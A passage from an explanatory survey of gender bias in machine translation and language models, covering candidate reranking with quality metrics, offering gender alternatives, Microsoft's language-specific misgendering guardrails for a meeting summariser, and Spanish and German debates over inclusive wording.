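
What counts as a good candidate can reverse when the gender is unknown. *Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation* (2026) describes a method in which GPT-4o-mini writes five Hindi candidates for a sentence and a program picks the one with the highest

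S(y) = 0.35 Q(y) + G(x, y) − 0.35 E(y)

Q estimates translation quality, G rewards a candidate for keeping the gender cue in the source x, and E penalises constructions that hide gender. In the ordinary Hindi sentence *usne kitāb paṛhī*, for example, the verb agrees with the word for "book", so the sentence can mean "he read the book" or "she read the book". The penalty prevents a loss of information when the English says *she*, but it would also discourage this construction when the English gives no gender and the construction is a natural neutral wording. A second version of the method also allows the Hindi word for "man" or "woman" where agreement alone would lose the cue.

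### Choosing by quality

A program that hasn't been given a gender to match can still choose the best translation from several candidates. Developers often do this with a quality-estimation metric, which scores a translation against the source without a human translation to compare it to. If two candidates differ only in gender and the source leaves the gender open, they should get the same score. Even a tiny difference matters because the program picks the candidate with the highest score. If the metric always gives the masculine version 0.86 and the feminine one 0.85, the program will choose the masculine version every time.

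*Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven metrics on translations from English into eight gendered languages. When the English didn't specify gender, most metrics scored masculine versions significantly higher than otherwise identical feminine ones. Most also scored neutral translations below gendered ones in Italian, Spanish and German, even though professional translators had written the neutral versions. When the English did specify gender, ten of the eleven metrics made more errors for women than for men.

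The researchers then had TowerInstruct write fifty candidates for each sentence of unknown gender in six languages, and used such a metric to pick one. They compared how often the output matched feminine and masculine reference translations, scoring equal numbers as zero and more masculine matches as negative. TowerInstruct's ordinary output scored −45.7. Choosing with CometKiwi 22, which is biased on such sentences, widened the gap to −46.8, while choosing with the fairer CometKiwi 23 XXL narrowed it to −43.5. Both changes were small, and nearly all of the masculine default remained even with the fairer metric.

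*GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2025), a larger test from the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation, covers more languages and jobs. Its source texts are short passages in English, Turkish and Finnish about people in a wide range of occupations, and they never reveal the person's gender. A language model translated each text twice into eleven gendered languages, referring to the person once as a man and once as a woman. After filtering, 8,771 texts remained for each of the 33 language pairs. In Italian, *Il Professore ha tenuto* ("the professor gave") becomes *La Professoressa ha tenuto*. In Russian, the noun *professor* stays the same and only the verb changes, from *pročital* to *pročitala*.

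Ten metrics scored both versions, and the researchers expressed the difference as a share of each metric's range R:

Δ = |M(masculine) − M(feminine)| / R × 100

All ten metrics gave significantly different scores to the two versions in every language. Average differences ran from 3 to 104 per cent of the range, R. No difference could exceed 100 per cent if R covered every individual score, so comparisons between metrics are rough.

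Results for particular jobs are clearer because they show the direction of the preference. Ships' engineers, plumbers and people who work with explosives were among the occupations with the strongest masculine preference. The top ten had average differences of 15 to 18 per cent. The metrics favoured the feminine for fashion models, child-care workers and midwives, but no occupation had a feminine preference above about 7 per cent. A program that chooses by these scores would therefore reproduce job stereotypes and add a general preference for men.

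The average difference also varied by target language. For English sources, it was about 26 per cent in Icelandic and Russian and 25 in Arabic, but 9 to 12 per cent in French, Greek, Portuguese and Spanish. These figures ignore direction, so they don't measure masculine preference. The Icelandic result is also doubtful, because the two versions in the published example differ by the titles *Herra* and *Frú*, "Mr" and "Mrs", not by an ending. When another language model checked a tenth of the pairs, it judged that only gender differed in 87 per cent of the Icelandic ones, the lowest figure of all. English sources seemed to produce larger differences than Turkish or Finnish ones, but this may be largely because the metric with the largest difference was run only on English.

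Grammatical agreement can make a metric's bias worse. Filandrianos and colleagues calculated what share of each text's words changed with the person's gender, and found that the score difference tended to grow with that share for every metric, though the correlations were mostly weak (0.22 or less, with one of 0.47). They suggest that a metric can penalise the same gender repeatedly, once each for the article, noun and adjective.

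### Correcting the metric

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *FairQE*, tried to repair the scores. GPT-4.1-mini finds the words that concern a person's gender and writes versions of the translation with the other genders. An ordinary metric then scores all of them. In a sentence of unknown gender, the bias b is the difference between the highest and lowest scores. If the gender is known, b is instead the amount by which a wrong version beats a right one. GPT-4.1-mini also gives its own score, and the program combines the two:

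final score = w × (language model's score) + (1 − w) × (metric's score), where w = 5b / (1 + 5b)

If the masculine version scores 0.86 and the feminine 0.82, b is 0.04 and w is one sixth. The ordinary metric still determines most of the result, and the language model's influence increases only as the bias grows.

For sentences of unknown gender, the researchers divided the feminine version's score by the masculine one's, so a ratio of 1 is ideal. The method raised CometKiwi 22's ratio from 0.983 to 0.995 in Spanish, from 0.978 to 0.986 in French and from 0.991 to 0.997 in Hindi. In Hindi sentences that revealed the gender, the original metric scored the right version higher only 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance, and the method raised this to 74 per cent.

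Even the best version of the method scored neutral translations slightly below gendered ones, with neutral-to-gendered score ratios of 0.992 in German, 0.995 in Spanish and 0.988 in Italian. These differences are small for a quality measure, but a program that picks the highest-scoring candidate could still reject the neutral one most of the time.

### Best of eight in English and Urdu

A language model can also score the candidates for fairness directly. Khan (2025), in *Mitigating Social Bias in English and Urdu Language Models*, tested this on 200 English sentences, each with one blank, and their Urdu translations. GPT-3.5 generated eight words for each blank. GPT-4o-mini scored every word from 0 to 1 for fairness and for how well it fitted the sentence, and the program chose the word with the highest average. The table compares this method with accepting the first answer.

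| | English | Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.9525 → 0.9765 | 0.755 → 0.96 |
| Fit | 0.985 → 1.0 | 0.85 → 0.9825 |

Choosing among candidates closed about half of the gap to a perfect fairness score in English and 84 per cent of it in Urdu. Taken at face value, these results mean that the constraint worked very well in a gendered language and removed most of the initial difference between the two languages' scores.

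However, the test hardly involved agreement. Each answer was one word in a sentence that someone had already written, so the model never had to make several words of its own agree in gender. Only some of the sentences concerned gender, and the rest covered subjects such as nationality, religion and disability.

GPT-4o-mini also supplied both the scores used to pick the winners and the final scores, which inflates the results. If all eight words are equally fair and the judge's scores contain normally distributed random errors, the best of the eight scores will be about 1.4 standard deviations above the average. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the score rises by 0.14 with no improvement in the text. This effect shrinks near the maximum of 1, where English started, so it could also make the Urdu gain look larger by comparison. Scores from a second model or human raters would have shown how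 much of the gain was real, but Khan used neither.

Raheem's 2026 follow-up compared choosing among candidates with explaining the problem and asking for a new word. Explaining and revising reduced bias most in all four models. Choosing takes little extra computation, however, because the candidates can be the most probable next words, which the model has already computed. In longer text, choosing word by word would bring back the problem of adjusted probabilities, since a fairer noun may not agree with an article already in place.

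### Returning both versions

If the source doesn't indicate the gender, a system can show several versions and let the user decide. In 2018, Google Translate began to show both a feminine and a masculine result when translating single English words such as "surgeon" into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and whole sentences from Turkish into English.

*A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes an earlier Google system that detected gender-neutral queries, translated each one once for each gender, and checked that the two translations differed only in gender. They often differed in other wording too, so the system failed to show both for up to 40 per cent of eligible queries. Its replacement translates the query once, rewrites the result for the other gender, and then makes the same check.

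The rewriting method cut unsupported gender choices by at least 90 per cent in translations into English from Hungarian, Finnish and Persian, and by 95 per cent in those from Turkish. In English, the rewriter mostly has to swap pronouns. Johnson gives no comparable figure for English-to-Spanish translation, which Google launched at the same time using the older method. According to its help page, Google offers gender-specific translations of single words in several languages and of short phrases and sentences in fewer. It lists the versions alphabetically by the name of the gender, so in English the feminine comes first.

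Two versions are not enough for a sentence about two people. "The secretary was angry with the boss" has four Spanish translations, and a system that offers only all-masculine and all-feminine versions omits the two in which the secretary and the boss have different genders. Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, pack all four into one output:

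(El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa)

Choosing independently in each bracket would give eight sentences, half of them with a mismatch such as *El secretario estaba enojada*. The model therefore also links each bracket to a person. The first two brackets refer to the secretary and must change together, while the third refers to the boss. The number of possible translations doubles with each additional person, but the output grows only with the number of gendered phrases.

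This approach requires training, so it is not strictly an output-level constraint. It is closely related to one, though, because the researchers produced much of the training data with the kind of restricted search that Saunders and colleagues used. The table shows how well the trained models recognised when to offer alternatives. Precision is the share of offers that were appropriate, and recall is the share of sentences needing alternatives that got them. The last column shows the difference in BLEU score between the masculine and feminine versions, first for an ordinary model and then for the one that offers alternatives.

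| English into | Precision | Recall | Masculine–feminine gap in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 86.7% | 87.5% | 8.6 → 0.8 |
| Spanish | 94.3% | 92.0% | 10.4 → 1.0 |
| French | 87.3% | 86.7% | 8.1 → 0.8 |
| Portuguese | 92.2% | 94.4% | 12.5 → 1.1 |
| Russian | 80.7% | 77.2% | 5.3 → 1.5 |
| Italian | 93.7% | 89.4% | 11.6 → 3.2 |

The gap shrank greatly in all six languages, and general translation quality fell by at most 0.7 BLEU points. The models linked 91 to 95 per cent of the brackets to the right person. For the rest, a user's choice could change the wrong word and break grammatical agreement. Apple's *Improving How Machine Translations Handle Grammatical Gender Ambiguity* reports that the company's Translate app has used the method since iOS 17 for English into Spanish, French and Portuguese.

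A general-purpose model can produce alternatives from an instruction alone, but less dependably. Sánchez, Andrews and colleagues (2023), in *Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, gave LLaMA-2 eight examples and asked for a masculine and a feminine version of each sentence. Measured against feminine references, its feminine versions scored more than 10 BLEU points higher than the single output of NLLB, a dedicated translation model. But it sometimes left out one or both versions. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar test in which ChatGPT was asked for every possible Italian version of 50 sentences. Half of its answers were incomplete, and all the missing versions had feminine forms. For one sentence, it offered translations that changed "mother" to "father", "brother" and "sister". A model can therefore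 still default to the masculine when told to include every gender, although GPT-4o gave roughly equal numbers of masculine and feminine versions in the test by Hackenbuchner and colleagues.

Offering both versions means the system doesn't have to guess a gender, and it works well for someone translating a message about a colleague whose gender they know. It works less well when nobody is there to choose, such as when a program translates thousands of product reviews or a chatbot writes a story. It also covers only two genders, and Apple lists neutral forms and references to non-binary people as unsolved problems. A firm that translates a job advertisement for "a lawyer" into Spanish gets *un abogado* and *una abogada*, but it needs one text that addresses every applicant.

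## Written instructions adapted to each language

Each language has its own ways of writing one text for applicants of any gender. An English advertisement can refer to the successful candidate as "they". A Spanish one can address *quienes soliciten el puesto*, "those who apply for the position", and a German one can ask for a *Fachkraft*, "skilled worker", a noun that is feminine whoever the worker is. A prompt can spell out these solutions so that the model doesn't have to work out fair wording for each language. In the broadest test of this idea, *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025), Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, wrote instructions for 42 languages and dialects and added them to the prompt of a program that summarises meetings. The instructions, which they call guardrails, were meant to prevent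 misgendering, which is referring to someone by a gender that isn't theirs.

### How the researchers wrote the guardrails

The researchers started from Microsoft's style guide, which has advice on inclusive writing for each language. Ten native speakers of each language rated their agreement with the advice from 1 to 5 and commented on it, and the researchers revised the guardrails in response. The average rating was 4.2, compared with 4.7 for English. About three quarters of the speakers had some training in linguistics, so their views may not be typical of the software's users.

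Many of the corrections were small. Korean speakers supplied a better gender-neutral word for people, and Japanese speakers pointed out that their language uses nouns more often than pronouns. Speakers of languages such as Finnish, Turkish and Hungarian questioned whether a guardrail about pronouns was necessary, since pronouns in those languages are already gender-neutral.

The German guardrail shows how far an adapted rule can depart from "use *they*". German has no equivalent, because the word for "they", *sie*, also means "she". The guardrail begins with nouns: "Use the suffixes -hilfe, -kraft, -personal, -schaft, -leute to create neutral forms". For instance, a teacher can be a *Lehrkraft* instead of a *Lehrer* or *Lehrerin*. General statements should use the plural or address the reader directly. Articles should replace possessives, so "his document" or "her document" becomes *das Dokument*,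 "the document". For real people, the model should use the pronouns they prefer.

Under these rules, "The new lawyer is tired" could become *Die neue juristische Fachkraft ist müde* ("The new legal professional is tired"). The feminine article and adjective agree with *Fachkraft*, not with the lawyer. The sentence loses some precision because not every legal professional is a lawyer.

The guardrail also allows the gender star, as in *Kolleg\*innen* ("colleagues"), but only when there is no other neutral option. Even then, the model should "only use it when the user has employed '\*' before". That condition was a compromise between German speakers who wanted the star and others who objected that it isn't standard spelling.

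Some of the guardrail's advice is hard to follow consistently. It recommends forming neutral nouns with *-schaft* but also replacing *Mannschaft*, "team", with *Team* or *Gruppe*. The objection to *Mannschaft* is presumably that it contains *Mann*, "man", but the guardrail wrongly presents it as an example of an invented word that sounds unnatural.

### The meeting summariser

Sitaram and colleagues needed meetings in which they knew each person's gender or knew that the text didn't reveal it. They wrote 20 scenarios set in places such as hospitals, schools and offices. In one, a man, a woman and a person "whose gender cannot readily be identified" discuss the launch of a new soap. Other scenarios include non-binary or genderfluid people.

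GPT-4o wrote a transcript of each meeting in each language. The researchers then had the same model check each transcript against the scenario and rewrite any that didn't match. After three or four rounds, native speakers corrected the remaining errors, paying particular attention to anyone whose gender was supposed to stay unknown. In a language like Polish, one past-tense verb can reveal a speaker's gender.

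GPT-4o then summarised every transcript twice, once with the guardrail in its prompt and once without. The researchers used the May 2024 version, which is far behind the leading models of late 2026, and tested no others. The budget limited human evaluation to 27 of the languages, with three native speakers judging the summaries in each.

They used two measures of misgendering. A summary contains a gender assumption if it gives a gender to someone whose gender the transcript doesn't reveal. It contains a gender mistake if it gives the wrong gender to someone whose gender is known. Suppose a transcript shows that Ana is a woman but doesn't reveal Alex's gender. In a Spanish summary, *Alex está cansado* ("Alex is tired", masculine) would be an assumption and *Ana está cansado* would be a mistake. A summary scores 0 or 1 on each measure, so misgendering one person counts as much as misgendering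 four.

A model can improve on one of these measures without improving on the other, as with the masculine default and the use of gender cues in translation. A third measure, quality, was scored from 0 to 2 on whether the summary was grammatical, fluent and complete, regardless of misgendering.

### What the native speakers found

The guardrails greatly reduced assumptions and had a smaller, less consistent effect on mistakes.

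| Measure | Without guardrail | With guardrail | Languages that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a gender assumption | 70% | 24% | 96% |
| Summaries with a gender mistake | 26% | 14% | 54% |
| Quality, from 0 to 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 65% |

The percentages in the last column correspond to 25, 14 and 17 of 26 languages, probably because the researchers treated English as a baseline and did not count it.

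Assumptions fell by about two thirds, and the evaluators agreed most closely on this measure, so the result is fairly reliable. Grammar and fluency did not obviously get worse, but the quality scale is coarse and the evaluators agreed least on it. Quality scores fell slightly in a few languages, including Hungarian, Korean and Dutch.

Mistakes fell by almost half on average, but much of the improvement came from large drops in languages such as Arabic, Czech, Welsh and Korean. Mistakes became more common in Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian. Sitaram and colleagues call these increases slight in their main discussion, but in a chart caption they describe the Russian increase as "very large" and include Dutch among the languages that got worse. Each language had only 20 transcripts, so one summary changes its rate by five percentage points. The small increases could be due to chance,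 but chance is a less convincing explanation for a very large one.

The researchers do not explain why mistakes increased in some languages. Grammatical gender doesn't neatly separate these languages from the ones that improved, since mistakes rose in Hungarian, which is genderless, and fell considerably in Arabic and Czech, which are gendered. Speakers' ratings of the style guide didn't predict success either. Spanish speakers gave it 4.7 and Russian and Ukrainian speakers gave it 4.5, all above average, yet mistakes rose in all three languages. Arabic speakers gave it a lower rating, 4.2, even though mistakes in Arabic fell.

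An increase in mistakes matters even when assumptions decrease. Someone who has told colleagues their gender, and then reads a summary that gets it wrong, gains little from the more careful treatment of other people in the meeting. A developer who looked only at the averages would install the Russian guardrail, although it may well have made the summaries worse for people whose gender was known.

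### What the automatic judge missed

Native speakers are expensive, so Sitaram and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as a judge. They compared its verdicts with the majority vote of the human evaluators using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what would be expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of cases in which the two verdicts match, and pₑ is the share that would match by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.42 for assumptions, 0.14 for mistakes and 0.03 for quality. The human evaluators' average agreement with one another was 0.75.

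A kappa of 0.14 means that agreement is only slightly better than chance. Suppose people find mistakes in 20 of 100 summaries and the judge also flags 20. Their verdicts would match in 68 per cent of cases by chance alone (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), and in about 72 per cent with a kappa of 0.14. Even with that much agreement, the judge would find only about six of the 20 summaries with mistakes and would wrongly flag 14 others.

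GPT-4o's errors as a judge would also have led a team that relied on it to look for problems in the wrong languages. Its ratings showed that the guardrails reduced mistakes in Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian, the four languages in which people had found increases. They showed slight increases in Italian, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Thai.

In another test, GPT-4o saw both summaries of a meeting together and had to choose the better one. In every language, it preferred the version with the guardrail when judging assumptions and mistakes, again missing the regressions. When judging quality, it chose whichever summary came first.

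Part of the difficulty was the definition of a mistake. With earlier versions of the judge's prompt, GPT-4o counted assumptions as mistakes, and the researchers had to repeat the distinction several times to prevent this. An automatic judge can still be useful when its task is narrower and someone has checked it, like the one Savoldi and colleagues used to label phrases as gendered or neutral. But a judge that is accurate on one task may not be accurate on another.

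### Which part of the prompt made the difference

The prompts leave some doubt about how much of the improvement came from adapting the rules. Both versions told the model to "Name and specify the gender of all participants first", which encourages it to guess when the transcript doesn't reveal someone's gender. The baseline of 70 per cent may therefore be higher than it would be for an ordinary meeting summariser, which wouldn't normally list everyone's gender.

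It also means that some of the assumptions had nothing to do with grammatical agreement, since even a Turkish summary can list a participant as male. The guardrail could reduce such assumptions just by discouraging the model from filling in unknown genders, without improving how the model handles articles, adjectives or verbs.

The version with the guardrail contained another addition. Before the language-specific advice came a general instruction to follow the guidelines "to avoid gender mistakes and assumptions". The comparison measures the combined effect of this sentence and the advice that followed it. Perhaps the German suffixes did most of the work, or perhaps a general warning would have been nearly as effective. Two more versions of the prompt would have helped to separate the possibilities:

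| Addition to the summary prompt | Tested? | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | The starting level of misgendering |
| General warning only | No | Whether the model can apply a broad aim in each language |
| English guardrail, unchanged | No | Whether a rule designed for English transfers |
| General warning and adapted guardrail | Yes | Whether adapted instructions reduce misgendering |

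The study shows that instructions written with speakers of each language can work in many languages. It didn't test an unchanged English guardrail, so it doesn't show whether one would work in those languages. This is its main limit for anyone asking whether English constraints carry over. GPT-4o might sensibly interpret "use *they*" as a request for neutral German, but it might just as easily produce an unnatural plural. One Russian speaker described using plural pronouns for this purpose as very unnatural.

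The French tests by Jourdan and colleagues suggest that a list of suitable forms is not enough by itself, since models that had one still rarely used the forms. But Jourdan and colleagues wanted the models to use new forms when translating, whereas Sitaram and colleagues mostly wanted GPT-4o to avoid assigning people a gender, which it can often do with familiar words.

### What speakers accept as fair wording

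To adapt a rule, someone also has to decide what the model should write, and speakers of the same language disagree about this. The table gives some of the agreement scores for the original style guide, with comments from the speakers. Since each score comes from only ten people, small differences mean little.

| Language | Agreement (1 to 5) | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Welsh | 4.8 | Neutral constructions are simple |
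| English | 4.7 | Some readers will reject *they* for political reasons |
| Spanish | 4.7 | New forms can produce malformed sentences |
| Ukrainian | 4.5 | Writers increasingly prefer generic terms to masculine ones |
| Arabic | 4.2 | A sentence can be politically correct but ungrammatical, or the reverse |
| Croatian | 3.9 | No solution will satisfy everyone |
| German (Germany and Switzerland) | 3.7 and 3.8 | Speakers disagree about the gender star |
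| Hebrew | 3.4 | Dots and dashes inside words are not accepted and disrupt reading |

English speakers have this dispute too. One said it took half a book to get used to singular *they*. But their dispute is about a word everyone already knows, while several of the others concern forms with no agreed spelling or pronunciation.

In Spanish, even neutral wording made of ordinary words can be controversial. Spain's language academy, the Real Academia Española (RAE), holds that the masculine already includes everyone in many contexts. It has rejected the ending *-e*, as in *chiques* for *chicos* ("kids"), as unnecessary and foreign to Spanish word formation, according to ensegundos.do's *Lenguaje inclusivo* (2020). In February 2024, the RAE responded to guidelines from the governing board of Spain's parliament, welcoming their advice to avoid *-e*, *-x* and *@* as endings and not to overuse pairs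 such as *los parlamentarios y las parlamentarias* (*Nota de la Real Academia Española*, 2024).

The academy and the parliament disagree about replacing the masculine with other phrases. The parliament's guidelines recommend *las personas usuarias* for *los usuarios*, "the users". The academy considers this very forced and argues that such changes can alter the meaning, because *los viajeros* can simply be the passengers on a train, while *las personas viajeras* suggests people who like to travel. It also objects to replacing *están capacitados para* ("they are qualified to") with *son capaces de* ("they are capable of"). A person can be capable of a job without having qualified for it.

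These objections matter for how researchers score a constraint. An automatic judge that checks only whether a phrase reveals a person's gender would count *las personas usuarias* as a success. The parliament's board would agree, but the academy would consider the phrase poor Spanish. By the academy's standard, a model that wrote *los usuarios* for a mixed group would not have made a mistake. However, the academy doesn't claim that the masculine is inclusive in every case, and its position doesn't justify calling a particular person of unknown gender *el abogado cansado* in a meeting summary.

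The academy's position remains controversial. In November 2026, the television presenter María Patiño criticised it for not accepting inclusive language, as Gomes (2026) reported in *Patiño afea a la RAE por el lenguaje inclusivo y Pérez-Reverte 'flipa'*. El Plural's *¿Y ahora qué pasa con la RAE?* (2026) describes the replacement of the academy's director, Santiago Muñoz Machado, as the start of a new phase, but a new director may not change the academy's policy on gender.

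### The German ruling on the star

The German dispute is mainly about spelling. The Rat für deutsche Rechtschreibung, or Council for German Orthography, proposes changes to the official spelling rules used in schools and public administration across the German-speaking countries. In July 2023, it declined to recommend that those rules include the gender star, underscore or colon inside words. It confirmed the decision that December in *Geschlechtergerechte Schreibung* (2023), which also states that everyone should be addressed in gender-fair language. The council considers this a task for society that spelling rules can't accomplish.

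The council is cautious because it wants gender-fair texts to be correct, readable and legally unambiguous, without making written German harder to learn. Blind people should be able to have the texts read aloud. The texts should also be automatically translatable as far as possible, because several German-speaking regions have more than one official language. A star inside a word makes some of these goals harder to meet. Neutral nouns like *Lehrkraft* meet them more easily, which may be why the Microsoft guardrail puts such nouns first.

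At its July meeting, the Rechtschreibrat voted unanimously to classify forms such as the star and underscore as special characters. This was not a ban, but council member Lobin recalls in *Was der Rechtschreibrat beschlossen hat* (2023) that some media reported a continuing ban, while others wrote that the forms were now halfway to recognition. The official rules of 2024 still don't provide for the star or underscore, as the Deutscher Kulturrat's *Vielfalt in der Sprache schützen und fördern* (2025) points out, but they don't bind writers of fiction. A statement from Universität Gießen argues that nothing in the rules or the council's text justifies marking the forms as errors in school. The council describes usage as still in flux and plans to keep observing it.

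Opponents of the new forms have practical reasons that don't depend on hostility to the people the forms are meant to include. Readers may find the star harder to read, learners have more to master, and official documents need wording that everyone interprets the same way. In 2025 Karin Prien, a federal minister, banned the special characters in her ministry's own communications, saying this would make them easier to read, according to a statement hosted by Universität Rostock. The ministry uses paired masculine and feminine forms instead.

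Supporters reply that paired forms leave out people who are neither men nor women, and that the masculine isn't neutral in practice. The French experiments with *musiciens* that Gygax and colleagues describe support the second point. In the podcast *Episode 12. Kann Sprache gleichzeitig korrekt, barrierefrei und gendergerecht sein?*, with Lobin as guest, Großmann and Oktar (2026) conclude that gender-fair German is compatible with both the spelling rules and accessible writing. The Rostock statement objects to suppressing new usage before it has time to develop.

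Usage can change quickly. Sitaram and colleagues cite the Swedish neutral pronoun *hen*, which was first proposed in 1966. Some Swedish media banned it in 2012, but by 2015 the Swedish Academy had added it to its word list. A guardrail based on today's accepted usage may therefore need revision within a few years. The German star won't necessarily gain acceptance the same way, because *hen* is one new word, while the star affects thousands of nouns and the articles and adjectives that go with them.

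Even within one government, a single rule for German would not suit everyone. In December 2026, *Ministerien handhaben Gendersprache sehr unterschiedlich* (2026) reported a survey by *Der Spiegel* which found that federal ministries differed widely on gender-inclusive language and that only the Foreign Office strictly enforced a ban. A model would break the Foreign Office's rules by writing *Kolleg\*innen*, but if it never used the star, it would disappoint writers elsewhere who consider it the fairest form.

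The Microsoft guardrail handles this by following the user, which seems a sensible default. But it can't distinguish a user who avoids the star on principle from one who hasn't needed it yet. A meeting summary also goes to everyone who attended, and they may not agree about the star.

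## Is grammatical gender the cause? Gendered and genderless languages compared

With the Microsoft guardrails, gender mistakes fell in Arabic and Czech, which have grammatical gender, but rose in Hungarian, which doesn't. Self-debiasing brought no real improvement in Bengali, which also lacks grammatical gender. Grammar is still the most obvious explanation for problems in a language like Spanish, but Spanish also differs from English in how much training text is available to models, how much safety training developers do in it, and what its speakers tend to believe about men and women.

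Any of these differences could make a model more biased or a constraint less effective. They lead to different predictions for Spanish, which has grammatical gender and plenty of training text, and for Persian, Basque and Korean, which are genderless. Researchers usually class Persian and Basque as short of good training text, while Korean has more.

| Possible cause | Prediction for Spanish | Prediction for Persian, Korean and Basque |
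|---|---|---|
| Grammatical gender | Clearly worse than English | No worse than English |
| Scarce training text | Close to English | Worse than English, especially in Basque |
| Weaker general ability | Close to English in strong models | Worse wherever the model also writes or translates badly |
| English-centred safety training | Worse than English | Worse than English, even in Korean |
| Different social stereotypes | Depends on Spanish-speaking societies | Differs among the three, following each society |

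Several of these causes can operate at once, so the most useful comparisons change one factor and hold the others nearly constant.

### Grammatical gender in image prompts

The clearest evidence that grammar matters comes from image generators. *Beyond Content* (Saeed, Raza and colleagues, 2025) introduces GRAMVIS, a test built from nouns whose grammatical gender conflicts with a stereotype. The French *une sentinelle*, "a guard", is feminine although people tend to picture a man, and *un commérage*, "gossip", is masculine although people associate gossip with women. The test uses 40 such nouns in each of French, Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. The researchers put each noun, and its English and Chinese equivalents, into four prompts asking for a picture of one person. DALL-E 3, Ideogram v3 and Flux Pro 1.1 produced 28,800 images, and a vote among three vision models decided whether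 each was labelled as showing a man or a woman.

| Share of images showing men | English prompts | Chinese prompts | Prompts in the five gendered languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine nouns for stereotypically feminine ideas | 22% | 32% | 73% |
| Feminine nouns for stereotypically masculine ideas | 65% | 80% | 62% |

Compared with English, masculine nouns had a very large effect, but feminine nouns raised the share of women by only three points. The paper's abstract implies a rise of ten points, from 28 to 38 per cent, but the English figure in the detailed results is about 35 per cent.

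The imbalance makes sense if switching from English to a gendered language does two things. It may shift all images toward men by some amount m, and it may also pull each image toward the noun's grammatical gender by an amount g. For masculine nouns the two add up, and for feminine nouns they work against each other:

m + g = 73 − 22 = 51

m − g = 62 − 65 = −3

This gives m = 24 and g = 27. With Chinese as the comparison, m falls to about 12 while g stays close to 30. The calculation is rough because it assumes that masculine and feminine nouns have equally strong effects. But it suggests that grammar has a substantial effect whichever comparison language is used, and that the general shift toward men has some other cause.

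Scarce training text doesn't explain the effect of grammatical gender. For masculine nouns, the average rise over English was larger in German, Spanish and French (51 to 59 points) than in Italian and Russian (41 to 48 points), which Saeed and colleagues class as having less training text. A model apparently needs a lot of text to learn the association.

English-centred training may explain part of the general shift. For the stereotypically masculine ideas, DALL-E 3 drew women in about 49 per cent of images from English prompts, 35 per cent from prompts in the gendered languages and 19 per cent from prompts in Chinese, which has no grammatical gender. Saeed and colleagues attribute the gap between English and Chinese to efforts to reduce bias in English, though they did not test this. Different stereotypes in Chinese are a less likely explanation, because Flux drew women about equally rarely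 from English and Chinese prompts.

Some details of the test weaken it. The French prompts repeat the gender cue because their participles and adjectives agree with the noun. The Spanish *boxeadora* refers to a female boxer, so drawing a woman is correct. The German *Wildfang* is paired with the English "tomboy", which already means a girl and so lowers the English share of men. GRAMVIS shows that models confuse grammatical gender with a person's gender, but it doesn't show how well a constraint on text would work, because an image generator doesn't have to make its own words agree.

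### Stereotypes in thirty European languages

The widest comparison for text is *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025), which tested 24 models in English and 29 other European languages. Twenty of the languages mark gender on nouns, adjectives or verbs. The other ten mark it only in pronouns, as English and Dutch do, or not at all, as in Finnish and Turkish.

The test sentences express 16 stereotypes, such as that women are emotional or that men are leaders. Some translations come in two versions. "I gave up easily without a fight" begins *Mi sono arreso* in Italian if the speaker is a man and *Mi sono arresa* if she is a woman. Where the translation doesn't reveal the speaker's gender, the researchers added a phrase such as "he said" or "she said". They then calculated how strongly a model prefers the masculine version:

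r = L(masculine) / (L(masculine) + L(feminine))

L is the average likelihood per token, so an r of 0.5 means no preference. The overall stereotype score compares two averages:

g = average r for stereotypes about men / average r for stereotypes about women

A score above 1 means that the model favors the masculine more when a sentence fits a stereotype about men. Because the score is one average divided by another, it leaves out much of the masculine default. A model with averages of 0.60 and 0.50 scores 1.2, and so does a model with averages of 0.84 and 0.70, which favors the masculine much more overall. Grammar could therefore strengthen the default considerably without changing this score.

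All the models showed similar stereotypes across languages. The strongest were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. Scores rose with model size and were generally higher in languages that a model officially supports. Rowe and colleagues did not test whether the 20 gendered languages differed from the other ten, and the patterns they report relate to model size and language support rather than grammar.

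Their selection of sentences also left out much of what makes gendered languages difficult. They kept a gendered pair only if the two versions differed by at most two letters in a single word. A sentence like the one about the tired Spanish lawyer, in which four words change, would not qualify. The results therefore provide little evidence about stereotypes in sentences where gender agreement affects several words.

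Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BIASEDTALES-ML*, did compare the two groups of languages, using about 350,000 children's stories. They asked three open models for bedtime stories for a boy, a girl or a child, and another model extracted the adjectives that describe the main character. They measured the difference between boys' and girls' stories as

JSD = ½ D(P_boy ‖ M) + ½ D(P_girl ‖ M)

Here P_boy and P_girl are the frequencies of the adjectives in each set of stories, M is their average, and D measures how far one set of frequencies is from another. The result is zero if both sets use the same adjectives equally often.

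Llama-3.1-8B differentiated more between boys and girls in Spanish, Russian and Arabic than in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Qwen-3-8B differentiated about equally in both groups. Because the two models wrote in the same languages, grammar can't have produced Llama's gap by itself. Counting *curioso* and *curiosa* ("curious") as two adjectives would inflate the scores for gendered languages, but for both models.

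Grammar should also affect gender bias more than other kinds of bias, since Spanish grammar doesn't mark a lawyer's race or religion. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) reports scores for gender, racial and religious stereotypes, averaged over six models. The French figures below combine its separate averages for open and commercial models.

| Stereotype | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
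| Gender | 0.247 | 0.310 | 0.250 |
| Race | 0.245 | 0.305 | 0.285 |
| Religion | 0.257 | 0.330 | 0.317 |

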